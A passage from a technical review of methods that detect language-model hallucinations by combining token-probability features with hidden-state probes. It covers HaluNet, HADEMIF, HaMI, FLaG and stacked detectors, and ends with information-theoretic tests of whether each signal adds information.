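Adding the output features raised the AUROC by 7.0 points over the distances alone and by 5.4 points over both layer measures together. The cosine similarities added 3.0 points without the output features but only 1.4 with them, so about half of their contribution overlapped with the token probabilities. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, which leaves about 200 for testing and gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly two points. The gain from the output features is therefore probably real, but the smaller differences are uncertain.

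The ablation has no row for output features alone, so it can't show how much the layer statistics add to them. The nearest substitute is a comparison on HaluEval with the four-feature probability method of Quevedo and colleagues. HalluShift was much more accurate on dialogue (88% against 66%), slightly more accurate on summaries (99% against 98%) and less accurate on question answering (92% against 95%). However, the two detectors took their features from different language models.

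### A branch for each signal

*HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the raw hidden states and reduces their size inside the classifier. For each token, it uses the log-probability, the entropy at that position and the hidden state at layer 20. A separate branch of the network turns each input into a vector of 64 numbers, so a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a single entropy value take up equal space when the network combines them.

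In one design, the branches for log-probability and entropy each average their values over the answer and pass the result through two small layers. The hidden-state branch uses two convolutions, which apply the same set of weights at every position. Each convolution covers a token and its two neighbours, so together they cover a window of five tokens. This lets the branch respond to local changes along the answer before it averages over all positions.

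One way to combine the branches is attention. This is a new set of learned weights, separate from the attention inside the language model. For branch vectors *h*<sup>(1)</sup>, *h*<sup>(2)</sup> and *h*<sup>(3)</sup>,

$$\alpha^{(f)}=\frac{\exp\!\big(w^{\top}\tanh(W_a h^{(f)})\big)}{\sum_{f'}\exp\!\big(w^{\top}\tanh(W_a h^{(f')})\big)},\qquad h_{\text{fused}}=\sum_f \alpha^{(f)}h^{(f)}$$

The matrix *W*<sub>*a*</sub> and the vector *w* give each branch a score, and a softmax turns the three scores into shares. If the log-probability branch scores 1, the entropy branch 0 and the hidden-state branch 2, their shares are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The scores depend on the answer, so the network can give the most weight to hidden states for one answer and to entropy for another. The alternative is to concatenate the three vectors and pass all 192 numbers through another small network.

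The paper's first version reports that its main results came from concatenation, but attention is the preferred method in the revised version. Both versions give identical scores for questions without a passage, so it is unclear which method produced them. The choice probably matters little, because more elaborate ways of combining the branches did not consistently improve the results.

#### Training on a judge's labels

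Tong and colleagues trained HaluNet on answers generated by Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-14B at a low sampling temperature, with up to 10,000 answers per dataset. A language-model judge compared each answer with the reference and any supporting passage, and labelled it as supported or not.

In the training data for SQuAD and TriviaQA, about half the questions came with a passage. On SQuAD, Llama-3-8B hallucinated on 82% of test questions without the passage and 17% with it. A detector could have done well on a mixed test set just by recognising whether the passage was there. Tong and colleagues prevented this by testing the two conditions separately.

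They also tested how much the judge's mistakes might matter. Randomly flipping 5% to 20% of the training labels lowered the AUROC on SQuAD by less than 0.01, and flipping 30% lowered it by 0.036. A real judge's mistakes are not random, so three annotators also labelled 300 answers by hand. The team removed 16 ambiguous cases, and on the human labels for the remaining 284, HaluNet had an AUROC of 0.874, against 0.835 for a logistic regression. HaluNet's advantage therefore does not seem to come only from imitating the judge, although the size of the gap is uncertain with so few answers.

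#### The network or the second signal

The logistic regression uses the same three kinds of features as HaluNet, so comparing the two measures the benefit of the network's design, not the benefit of combining signals.

| Model and questions | Logistic regression | HaluNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD with passage | 0.748 | 0.839 | 0.091 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA with passage | 0.854 | 0.893 | 0.039 |
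| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.804 | 0.810 | 0.006 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.900 | 0.922 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Open | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-14B, SQuAD | 0.753 | 0.755 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.846 | 0.894 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-Open | 0.804 | 0.810 | 0.006 |

The network helps considerably when questions come with a passage, but four of the six differences without a passage are below 0.01, which is less than the variation between training runs. For example, HaluNet scored 0.827 on SQuAD without passages when the label-noise experiment left the labels unaltered, 0.017 above the main result for the same model and questions.

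The gap between the logistic regression and an output signal alone is much larger. For Llama-3-8B without passages, predictive entropy had AUROCs of 0.710 on SQuAD, 0.711 on TriviaQA and 0.663 on NQ-Open. The logistic regression scored 0.09 to 0.19 higher. Training alone can't explain the improvement, because a logistic regression on a single number can only keep or reverse the order of the answers. Most of the gain must come from the added features, and the hidden states are by far the largest part of those.

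Tong and colleagues also trained HaluNet on different subsets of its inputs and presented the results as a heat map. Hidden states contributed the most, and adding log-probability or entropy often improved the score further. Log-probability and entropy partly duplicated each other, as expected, since both are computed from the same distribution. Using all three inputs gave the most reliable results across datasets. This comparison is the most direct evidence on redundancy, and it suggests that the probabilities make a modest contribution. But if the differences in the heat map are as small as those between the network and the logistic regression, it would take repeated runs to separate them from chance.

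Two other tests examined which layers and tokens are most useful to HaluNet. The middle third of the layers gave the best average AUROC in five of six combinations of model and dataset. On SQuAD without passages, HaluNet reached an AUROC of 0.804 using the first three tokens of each answer, 0.824 using the first ten, and 0.827 using up to 50. Most of the answers were short, so the token results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on longer text.

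### Correcting the model's own probabilities

A combined detector can also change what the language model writes. In *HADEMIF*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree on output features and a small neural network on hidden states. They then used both to adjust the logits before the model chose each token.

The tree uses eight features:

- the maximum, minimum and average of the token probabilities
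- the entropy
- the margin, and the average gap among the ten highest probabilities
- the similarity of the logits across three responses to the same question
- the length of the logit vector

The average of the probabilities is useless as defined, because the probabilities sum to one and so their average is always one divided by the vocabulary size. The norm of the logit vector, however, can carry information that the probabilities lack, because adding the same number to every logit changes the norm but not the probabilities.

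An ordinary decision tree makes hard choices, such as "is the entropy above 0.5?", which cannot be trained by small adjustments. This tree uses soft ones. For a feature ξ with one cut point β,

$$\psi(\xi)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(\xi,\;2\xi-\beta)}{\tau}\right)$$

gives the degree to which ξ falls below or above the cut. With β = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, a value of 0.6 belongs 27% to the lower range and 73% to the upper, while a value of 0.9 belongs 98% to the upper. Multiplying these shares across all the features gives a weight for each leaf of the tree, and a final layer turns the weights into a hallucination probability. One of the learned rules accepts an answer despite high entropy if the responses agree and the margins are wide, a pattern that a threshold on entropy alone would miss.

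The second network takes the hidden state just before the logits and produces a number *H*<sup>s</sup> for every token in the vocabulary. With *H*<sup>o</sup> as the tree's hallucination probability and *u* as the logits, the corrected probability of token *y* is

$$\hat p(y)=\frac{\exp\!\big(u_y-H^{o}\ln H^{s}_y\big)}{\sum_v \exp\!\big(u_v-H^{o}\ln H^{s}_v\big)}$$

Suppose only "Sydney" and "Canberra" are possible, with logits of 6 and 5. If *H*<sup>o</sup> is 0, the probabilities stay at 0.73 and 0.27. If *H*<sup>o</sup> is 0.8 and the second network gives "Sydney" 0.9 and "Canberra" 0.1, the corrected logits are 6.08 and 6.84, and "Canberra" becomes more likely, with a probability of 0.68. The output features determine the strength of the correction, and the hidden state determines which tokens benefit.

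Zhou and colleagues trained both networks to make the reference answers more probable, so they needed no answers labelled as hallucinations. The training objective therefore does not require the tree's output to match the actual error rate.

Their main results concern calibration. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and used GPT-4 to judge correctness. The table shows averages over five short-answer datasets for Llama-2-7B. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

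| Method | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy in the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.118 | 0.206 | 45.1% |
| LitCab | 0.089 | 0.199 | 45.0% |
| LitCab with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.196 | 45.0% |
| HADEMIF | 0.070 | 0.182 | 52.0% |
| HADEMIF with fine-tuning | 0.058 | 0.178 | 54.1% |

LitCab, an earlier method, corrects the logits with a single linear layer on the hidden state, so it is the closest comparison here to HADEMIF without output features. HADEMIF performs better on average, but its hidden-state network is also larger and nonlinear, which could explain the difference. The improvement varied greatly between datasets. Calibration error fell from 0.171 to 0.034 on NQ-Open, but only from 0.094 to 0.083 on the science questions in SciQ. On paragraph-length answers, HADEMIF without fine-tuning and LitCab both had an average error of 0.102, compared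 with 0.107 for the original model.

Zhou and colleagues did not test the system with either network removed. They replaced the tree with an older design that has a fixed number of cut points, which raised the error on NQ-Open to 0.045, but that design uses the same output features. They also report AUROCs for the tree alone on LLaMA-7B. With sentence similarity as the measure of correctness, the tree scored 0.772 on NQ-Open and 0.843 on TriviaQA, while perplexity scored 0.740 and 0.836, so eight output features together were only slightly better than one. The tree's most useful feature was the similarity of the three responses, which requires the model to answer each question three times.

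### The size of the gains

Measuring what each signal adds requires three classifiers of the same kind: one trained on output features, one on hidden states and one on both. Alansari and colleagues trained all three in CrossHallu, but the published tables for the four systems above do not contain a full set of scores.

The two gains that can be calculated are similar in size but measure different things. Liu and colleagues added hidden states to a summary of the probabilities, while Dasgupta and colleagues added probabilities to a summary of the internal vectors. Starting from that summary left more room for improvement than starting from the whole final hidden state would have.

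The table gives AUROCs, with gains calculated before rounding. The figures for Liu and colleagues are averages over all 12 combinations of model and task. A blank means the paper's tables do not report the score.

| System | Model and data | Best single signal | Both signals | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (Liu and colleagues) | Three models, four tasks | 0.769 (output) | 0.813 | 0.044 |
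| HalluShift (Dasgupta and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.846 (layer statistics) | 0.899 | 0.054 |
| HaluNet (Tong and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, SQuAD with passage | | 0.839 | |
| HaluNet (Tong and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA with passage | | 0.893 | |
| HADEMIF (Zhou and colleagues) | LLaMA-7B, NQ-Open | 0.772 (output) | | |
| HADEMIF (Zhou and colleagues) | LLaMA-7B, TriviaQA | 0.843 (output) | | |

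## Using one signal to weight, select or route the other

A logistic regression on concatenated features adds the contributions of the two signals, so it can't learn that the same hidden state means something different depending on whether the language model is confident. Some detectors are designed to capture this interaction by letting output signals change how the classifier uses the hidden states.

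### Scaling hidden states

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) introduced HaMI, a detector based on multiple instance learning. HaMI treats an answer as a bag of tokens and assumes that a wrong answer contains a few bad tokens and a right answer none. A small network scores every token's hidden state, and HaMI averages the top tenth or so of the scores (two tokens in a ten-token answer). Training raises this average for wrong answers and lowers it for right ones, so HaMI needs labels only for whole answers.

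Before scoring a hidden state *h*, HaMI multiplies it by a number:

$$h'=(1+\lambda P)\,h$$

The constant λ is normally 1. Niu and colleagues tried three choices of *P*: the token's probability, the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the share of sampled answers that mean the same as this one.

Suppose a model answers the Australian question six times, with "Sydney" four times and "Canberra" twice. For a "Sydney" answer, the agreement *P* is 4/6, or 0.67, so with λ = 1 the factor 1 + λ*P* is 1.67. A hidden state of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (5, 6.67), which has length 8.33. For a "Canberra" answer, the factor is 1.33 and the same state would become (4, 5.33). *P* changes the length of the hidden state but not its direction. A linear score *w* · *h* + *b* becomes (1 + λ*P*)(*w* · *h*) + *b*, so *P* amplifies the evidence already in the hidden state.

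| Choice of *P* | Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | Mistral-Nemo-12B, TriviaQA | Mistral-Nemo-12B, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.783 | 0.883 | 0.813 |
| Token probability | 0.856 | 0.782 | 0.884 | 0.825 |
| Sequence score | 0.871 | 0.787 | 0.897 | 0.831 |
| Agreement | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.903 | 0.837 |

Agreement helped most, raising the AUROC by 2.0 to 4.3 points. The paper's text claims improvements of up to 6.7%, but its table does not support that figure. The sequence score added 0.4 to 1.8 points, and the token probability added almost nothing in three of the four settings. Each test set had only about 400 examples, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But agreement improved the detector in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, by about 2.5 points on average.

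The token probability and the sequence score come from the same pass through the model as the hidden states. Measuring agreement requires sampling several more answers and using a second model to compare their meanings, and the extra sampling may account for much of its advantage.

Agreement is closely related to semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. Their method groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of each group's share of the answers. Four answers of "Sydney" and two of "Canberra" give 0.64 nats, and six of "Sydney" give 0. Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so "Sydney" and "Canberra" receive the same score, whereas HaMI's agreement differs between them. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC over four datasets was 0.786 for semantic entropy, 0.812 for HaMI without agreement and 0.845 for HaMI with it. Combining agreement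 with hidden states therefore beat using either kind of signal alone, although semantic entropy was at a disadvantage because it was not trained on labels.

### Widening the margin, and doing without agreement

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, analysed why the scaling helps. Let *Z* be HaMI's raw score for an answer, with positive values indicating a hallucination. The margin is *Z* for a wrong answer and −*Z* for a right one, so it is positive whenever the detector is correct. In their experiments, scaling by agreement lowered the scores:

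$$\tilde Z = Z-\lambda P\,C$$

Here *C* measures how quickly an answer's score falls as its hidden states grow longer. A lower score widens the margin of a right answer and narrows that of a wrong one. The average margin therefore grows if there are enough right answers:

$$\frac{N_{\text{right}}}{N_{\text{wrong}}}>\frac{1}{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\text{mean of } PC \text{ over right answers}}{\text{mean of } PC \text{ over wrong answers}}$$

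Suppose *PC* averages 2 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones, so that 1/γ is 0.5. If 60 of 100 answers are right, the average margin rises by (60 × 2 − 40 × 1)/100, or 0.8, but if only 30 are right, it falls by 0.1.

On short-answer questions, Fujikawa and Sato measured values of 1/γ between 0.38 and 0.51. The lowest ratio of right to wrong answers was 0.52, for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, so the condition held there only narrowly.

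A wider average margin does not guarantee better detection. If scaling lowered every score by the same amount, the condition would hold for any dataset with more right answers than wrong ones, but the ranking and the AUROC would not change. The measured γ, however, means that scores fell about 2.0 to 2.6 times as far for right answers as for wrong ones, which tends to separate the two groups. Even then, the gain in AUROC can be small. For Llama-3.3-70B, HaMI's average margin was 38% wider with agreement than without it, but its AUROC was only about one point higher.

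Fujikawa and Sato then built a detector that uses hidden states alone. A shared layer turns each token's hidden state into 256 features. The detector keeps each feature's highest value across all tokens, and a linear layer turns these 256 values into a score. This max pooling keeps a brief signal that an average would dilute. The highest values can come from different tokens, so the detector can combine evidence from several parts of an answer.

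The table gives the average AUROC over TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaMI without agreement | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| HaMI with agreement | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Max pooling | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 |

Max pooling beat HaMI without agreement in all 12 settings, and on the two larger models it also had a higher average than HaMI with agreement. Once the hidden states are available, max pooling scores thousands of answers per second, while HaMI with agreement takes several seconds per answer because of the extra sampling and comparison.

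So a better way of pooling hidden states can improve detection about as much as adding the agreement signal. That doesn't make agreement redundant, because two detectors with the same AUROC can misclassify different answers. Testing for redundancy would require adding agreement to the max-pooling detector, which the main experiments don't do. With Llama-3.1-8B, HaMI with agreement remained about one point ahead, so agreement may contribute something that max pooling does not extract.

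Adding agreement made almost no difference on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. It changed HaMI's AUROC by between −0.8 and +0.1 points at limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens. Two long answers rarely make exactly the same claims, so each of the five samples probably formed its own cluster. Every answer would then have a *P* of 0.2, so all hidden states would be multiplied by 1.2, which adds no information. Max pooling had the highest AUROC in all six LongFact settings, although GPT-5 mini labelled these answers without references.

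### Choosing which tokens to read

Output signals can also determine which hidden states a probe uses. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, a paper for the AAAI conference, select tokens by a measure they call epistemic uncertainty. They take the *K* highest logits *a* at a position and treat them as amounts of evidence:

$$EU=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}$$

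In their example, Qwen2.5-7B names the president of the United States. Without any context, its top five logits are 30.62, 25.87, 25.75, 20.35 and 4.56, which gives an uncertainty of 5/112.15, or 0.045. When the prompt states that "Oliver Trump" won the election, the model gives the false name and its uncertainty falls to 0.033, so it is more confident in a wrong answer. Like the norm of the logit vector in HADEMIF, this measure can change while the probabilities stay the same. Adding 10 to every original logit, for example, would lower it from 0.045 to 0.031.

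The method ranks an answer's tokens by this uncertainty, averages the hidden states of a few selected tokens and feeds the average to a probe. The table shows average AUROCs over TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and a set of mathematics questions.

| Input | Fanar-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma3-12B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability, no probe | 0.709 | 0.667 | 0.678 | 0.685 |
| One token chosen by uncertainty | 0.751 | 0.720 | 0.702 | 0.724 |
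| Average over selected tokens | 0.777 | 0.749 | 0.779 | 0.768 |
| Last token | 0.745 | 0.770 | 0.791 | 0.768 |

Zhou and colleagues describe averaging over selected tokens as the best method overall, but it only ties with using the last token, which needs no selection. Averaging did better on all three datasets with Fanar-9B and worse on all three with Qwen2.5-7B. The probes clearly outperformed the log-probability, which shows that hidden states are useful but not that using uncertainty to select them helps.

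It is also unclear which tokens a detector should choose. The paper's conclusion favours tokens with high uncertainty, but in its comparison of selection rules on TriviaQA, one of the best rules averaged the five tokens with the lowest uncertainty and added the last token.

HaMI instead learns from the hidden states which tokens to use. When both versions used agreement weighting, learned selection beat using the last token by 0.7 to 3.0 points. The two studies used different data, so this is only weak evidence that learning which tokens to use is better than selecting them by uncertainty.

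### Routing answers to latent groups

The same evidence may mean different things in different contexts. A low token probability, for example, might be a warning in a common phrase but normal in a rare surname. *FLaG* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector with 64 groups, each with its own way of weighing the evidence.

The method's hidden-state inputs are the last token's vector, the average vector over the answer, and the difference between the average vectors for the answer and the prompt. Its other inputs are the mean, minimum and standard deviation of the log-probabilities, the mean entropy, the mean gap between the top two logits, the share of improbable tokens, and the answer's length. A small network merges all of these into one vector *r*.

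Each group *g* has a learned reference vector and a linear scoring rule, which gives the answer a truthfulness score *s*<sub>*g*</sub>. The detector computes the cosine similarity between *r* and each reference vector, divides it by 0.1 and applies a softmax, which gives every group a share π<sub>*g*</sub>. The final score is

$$s=\ln\sum_g \pi_g\,e^{s_g}$$

Suppose there are only two groups, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.7 and shares of 0.88 and 0.12. If the answer's score is −2 for the first group and +1 for the second, the final score is ln(0.88 × 0.135 + 0.12 × 2.718), or about −0.8. A weighted average would be −1.6. The formula therefore gives extra influence to a group with a high score, even if its share is small.

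Ye and colleagues trained the groups on labels of right and wrong answers, without labelling types of error. They used Qwen3-235B to judge correctness. In a human check of 100 answers, its judgments were correct 99% of the time, compared with 65% for BLEURT, which Dasgupta and colleagues used to label HalluShift's data.

The ablation uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Version | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA | Average |
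|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden-state features | 0.663 | 0.709 | 0.643 | 0.631 | 0.661 |
| No probability features | 0.712 | 0.748 | 0.726 | 0.690 | 0.719 |
| One group | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.726 |
| Weighted average of group scores | 0.738 | 0.773 | 0.736 | 0.727 | 0.744 |
| Full detector | 0.758 | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.744 | 0.763 |

This table includes results for each signal alone and for both together, which the published tables for the four systems in the previous section do not. Adding the probability features to the hidden states raised the AUROC by 2.7 to 5.4 points, and adding the hidden states to the probability features raised it by 8.6 to 11.4. Adding the probability features also added the answer's length, so length may account for part of the first gain. Using 64 groups instead of one added 2.9 to 4.6 points.

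These numbers warrant caution. Ye and colleagues used a single random seed and had about 200 TruthfulQA questions for testing. A version that used only the last token's hidden state scored 0.54 to 0.57, while a plain linear probe in the same paper reached 0.69 to 0.75, so some of the reduced versions may have trained badly. That would exaggerate the drops in score.

It is also unclear whether the groups represent different kinds of error. Ye and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to summarise the answers in four of the groups, and it described themes such as invented facts and logical contradictions. But a language model asked to find themes will usually find some, and the researchers did not check these against independent labels. TruthfulQA also provides only about 500 training answers, or about eight per group.

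The paper's theoretical argument for using many groups is weak in practice. The paper proves that with *K* groups and a vector *r* of *d* numbers, the error in approximating an ideal score can shrink in proportion to *K*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>. For this model *d* is 4,096, so going from one group to 64 lowers the error bound by only 0.1%.

### Averaging, gating and stacking separate detectors

Late fusion combines the scores of separately trained detectors, most simply by averaging them. If a probe gives an answer a risk of 0.8 and an entropy-based detector gives it 0.3, the average is 0.55. A weighted average can give the better detector more weight, but both averages require scores on a common scale.

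Stacking trains a second classifier, such as a logistic regression, on the detectors' scores. This classifier should be trained on answers that were not used to train either detector, or it will give too much weight to an overfitted probe. Gating chooses which detector to use in each case, for example by using the probe only when entropy is low.

The more complex methods may improve detection too little to justify using them. When *EnsemHalDet* combined detectors trained on different layers' hidden states, stacking and averaging differed by at most 0.004 in AUROC across six settings. Both came within about 0.02 of a single classifier trained on the concatenated hidden states. Ensembles beat the single classifier by a large margin, roughly 0.04 to 0.07, only when the features came from attention. An ensemble might help more when it combines token probabilities with hidden-state probes, because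 their errors may differ more than those of probes on different layers.

### Combining signals without hidden states

When an API returns token probabilities but not hidden states, users can combine the probabilities with the disagreement among sampled answers. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested this on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They usually sampled ten answers per question and used a separate encoder to group them by meaning.

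Like EigenScore, semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. All the samples had the same meaning in 39% of the hallucinated cases on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and in 99% on a set of financial summaries. Among questions whose samples all agreed in meaning, the median token uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven benchmarks. But 21% to 56% of these wrong answers had a lower token uncertainty than the median right answer.

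Pawar and colleagues compared three ways of combining the signals:

- CoCoA, an earlier method, multiplies an answer's negative log-probability by its average difference in meaning from the samples.
- Gated uses semantic entropy if there are at least two clusters. If there is only one, it uses a logistic regression on token features.
- Stacked trains one logistic regression on token and semantic features together, after reducing them to at most 15 principal components.

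Despite its name, Stacked concatenates features instead of combining the scores of separate detectors. CoCoA needs no labels, but it multiplies two factors, so its score is close to zero if either factor is, and it misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. Gated was designed for that case, but its two branches use different scales. For example, if ten samples split nine to one, semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, so Gated ranks that question below any single-cluster question with a predicted risk above 0.33.

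The table gives AUROCs for GPT-4.1-mini, using the best variant of each combination. The TopK score uses only token probabilities. It adds the average entropy to the variation in confidence between samples.

| Benchmark | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.508 | 0.747 | 0.704 | 0.631 | 0.763 |
| AmbigQA | 0.631 | 0.637 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.560 |
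| Financial summaries | 0.504 | 0.611 | 0.516 | 0.575 | 0.586 |
| HotpotQA | 0.504 | 0.664 | 0.696 | 0.677 | 0.628 |
| SQuAD | 0.454 | 0.451 | 0.575 | 0.753 | 0.762 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.475 | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.731 | 0.683 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.481 | 0.600 | 0.618 | 0.637 | 0.760 |

Across the 26 usable combinations of model and benchmark, Stacked had or shared the highest AUROC in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three and the semantic scores in one. Stacked was also the most consistent, with an AUROC within 0.05 of the best in 20 combinations. The counts are somewhat biased towards Stacked, because it had three variants and TopK had only one. No benchmark had more than 200 examples, and on each one the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one competitor's.

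CoCoA led on AmbigQA with all four models. Wrong answers there varied in meaning more often than on the other benchmarks, which makes disagreement more useful. Stacked did well on the finance and law questions, where a typical error changes one detail, such as the year in a date. Such an error barely alters the sentence's meaning as the encoder measures it, but it can lower the token's probability. On SQuAD, response length was the strongest feature, so Stacked's high score there may reflect the format of the answers. Gated's lead on the long documents is based on only 30 questions.

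With GPT-5.4, methods that need no labels scored best or tied for best on six of the seven benchmarks. Its interface returned only one candidate per token, so the trained classifiers had no information about alternatives. Pawar and colleagues found that keeping three candidates instead of one raised Stacked's average AUROC from 0.634 to 0.741 on the finance and law questions but made no difference on SQuAD.

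None of the study's 13 methods trains a classifier on the token features alone for every question. Stacked's lead over TopK could therefore come from its training or its larger set of token features, so it is unclear how much semantic disagreement contributes.

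## Testing whether the second signal adds information

Two detectors can both score well while catching the same errors, so high individual scores don't show that a system needs both signals. A combined detector that outperforms each signal alone is better evidence, but the improvement may come from a larger classifier or a weak baseline. A proper test starts with a definition of what one signal adds to the other.

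### Conditional mutual information

Let *Y* record whether an answer is wrong, *s* its output features and *h* its hidden-state features. The information that *h* adds to *s* is

$$I(Y;h\mid s)=H(Y\mid s)-H(Y\mid s,h)$$

Here *H*(*Y* | *s*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *s* is known. It equals the lowest average log loss that any classifier using *s* could reach. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a classifier gave to the true label, so a 90% prediction has a log loss of 0.11 nats if it comes true and 2.30 if it doesn't. The hidden-state features are redundant if *I*(*Y*; *h* | *s*) is zero. Conversely, by the data processing argument, *s* adds nothing to *h* when *h* is the full final hidden state and *s* is computed from it alone.

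In practice, researchers have to compare fitted classifiers, which never reach the minimum log loss, so the estimate can be too high or too low. The hidden states look more useful than they are if the classifier on *s* alone is poor, and less useful if the classifier on both signals is poor.

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) warn against the common shortcut of concluding that a model's output has lost information because a probe finds the right answer when the output is wrong. Suppose answers A and B are right equally often. The logit of A is always 0, while the logit of B is −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always chooses A because its logit is higher. A probe could find the right answer whenever the model is wrong, but so could a classifier that uses the logits, because B's logit shows which answer is right.

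They then compared two trained classifiers, one on the final hidden state of Pythia-1.4B and one on its logits for 25 candidate words. The model had to recall which of six words a prompt had paired with a given name. On 193 test questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the hidden state's advantage in log loss was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. This comparison comes close to estimating the conditional mutual information directly, but both classifiers were weak. The classifiers picked the right word 14% and 18% of the time, while guessing among the six words in the prompt would be right 17% of the time.

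### Why correlation misleads

The correlation between two signals may not show whether they are redundant. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. An entropy alarm and a probe alarm each flag 120 of the wrong answers and 80 of the correct ones, so 60% of the answers each alarm flags are wrong.

If the two alarms always fire on the same answers, the second adds no information. If they are instead independent given correctness, the probe alarm fires on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, whether or not the entropy alarm fires.

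| Alarms that fire | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Exactly one | 96 | 144 | 40% |
| Neither | 32 | 648 | 5% |

A user who checks every answer with at least one alarm catches 168 errors but also checks 152 false alarms. A user with less time can check only the answers with two alarms, and 90% of those are wrong. The AUROC rises from 0.75 with one alarm to 0.855 with both. The first alarm provides 0.106 nats of information about correctness, and the second adds 0.078.

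The two alarms still have a correlation of 0.25 because both fire more often on wrong answers. Any two useful detectors will correlate for this reason, even if their mistakes are unrelated. An alarm that fires at random is uncorrelated with any other alarm, so a low correlation doesn't by itself show that the second alarm adds information.

Combining signals that make different mistakes also doesn't guarantee a large improvement. One of the two independent alarms alone classifies 84% of the answers correctly, and someone who always knew which alarm to trust could classify 96% correctly. But the best rule that uses only the alarms, rejecting an answer only when both fire, gets 86.4% right.

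In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they combined human and AI judgements on 3,957 questions. The AI alone answered 65.3% correctly, and always choosing the better of the two answers would have raised this to 78.0%. But across 260 configurations, even the best automatic selection rule averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

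### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition splits what two signals reveal together into four parts. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, set out the relations between them. With *R* for redundant information, *U* for the information unique to each signal and *S* for synergy,

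$$I(Y;s,h)=R+U_s+U_h+S$$

$$I(Y;s)=R+U_s,\qquad I(Y;h)=R+U_h,\qquad I(Y;h\mid s)=U_h+S$$

Synergy is information that neither signal provides alone. The standard example, also used in *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (2021), is the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone is enough to predict the output, but together they determine it.

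Similarly, a hidden state might indicate only whether a word is a rare surname. This affects how a detector should treat a low token probability, even though it isn't evidence of an error on its own. A test for redundancy therefore needs at least one classifier that can learn interactions between the two signals, which a plain logistic regression can't.

The decomposition has four parts, but ordinary mutual information gives only three quantities. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that subtraction therefore can't separate the parts, so researchers have to choose an additional definition. Halder and colleagues define the unique information in *h* as the smallest value *I*(*Y*; *h* | *s*) could take if each signal kept its own relationship with *Y* but the two signals could otherwise be related in any way.

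Under this definition, neither alarm has any unique information, even when the two are independent. They have the same hit rate and the same false-alarm rate, so one permitted arrangement is that they always fire together, in which case neither adds anything to the other. The redundant part is 0.106 nats whether the alarms are independent or always fire together. When they are independent, the second alarm adds 0.078 nats, which count as synergy. A second signal can therefore be useful even when the redundant part is large. The sum *U*<sub>*h*</sub> + *S* distinguishes the two cases and doesn't depend on the chosen definition.

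No published study seems to apply this decomposition to output signals and hidden states as predictors of wrong answers. Halder and colleagues apply it to successive steps of a model's reasoning, to find steps that repeat earlier ones. They first sort the vectors that represent the steps into a few categories. Doing the same to hidden states might discard the information being tested.

### What a fair test requires

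Most researchers estimate the incremental gain in AUROC instead. A fair version of that test has six parts:

1. Train a classifier on each signal alone, with the same effort spent on tuning. Comparing a trained probe with raw entropy partly measures the benefit of training.
2. Add each signal to the other, because the two gains can differ greatly.
3. Keep all answers to a question on the same side of the split between training and test data.
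4. Compare the classifiers on the same resamples. This paired bootstrap draws test questions at random with replacement, computes the difference in AUROC and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.
5. Include the answer's length and the question's difficulty in the baseline.
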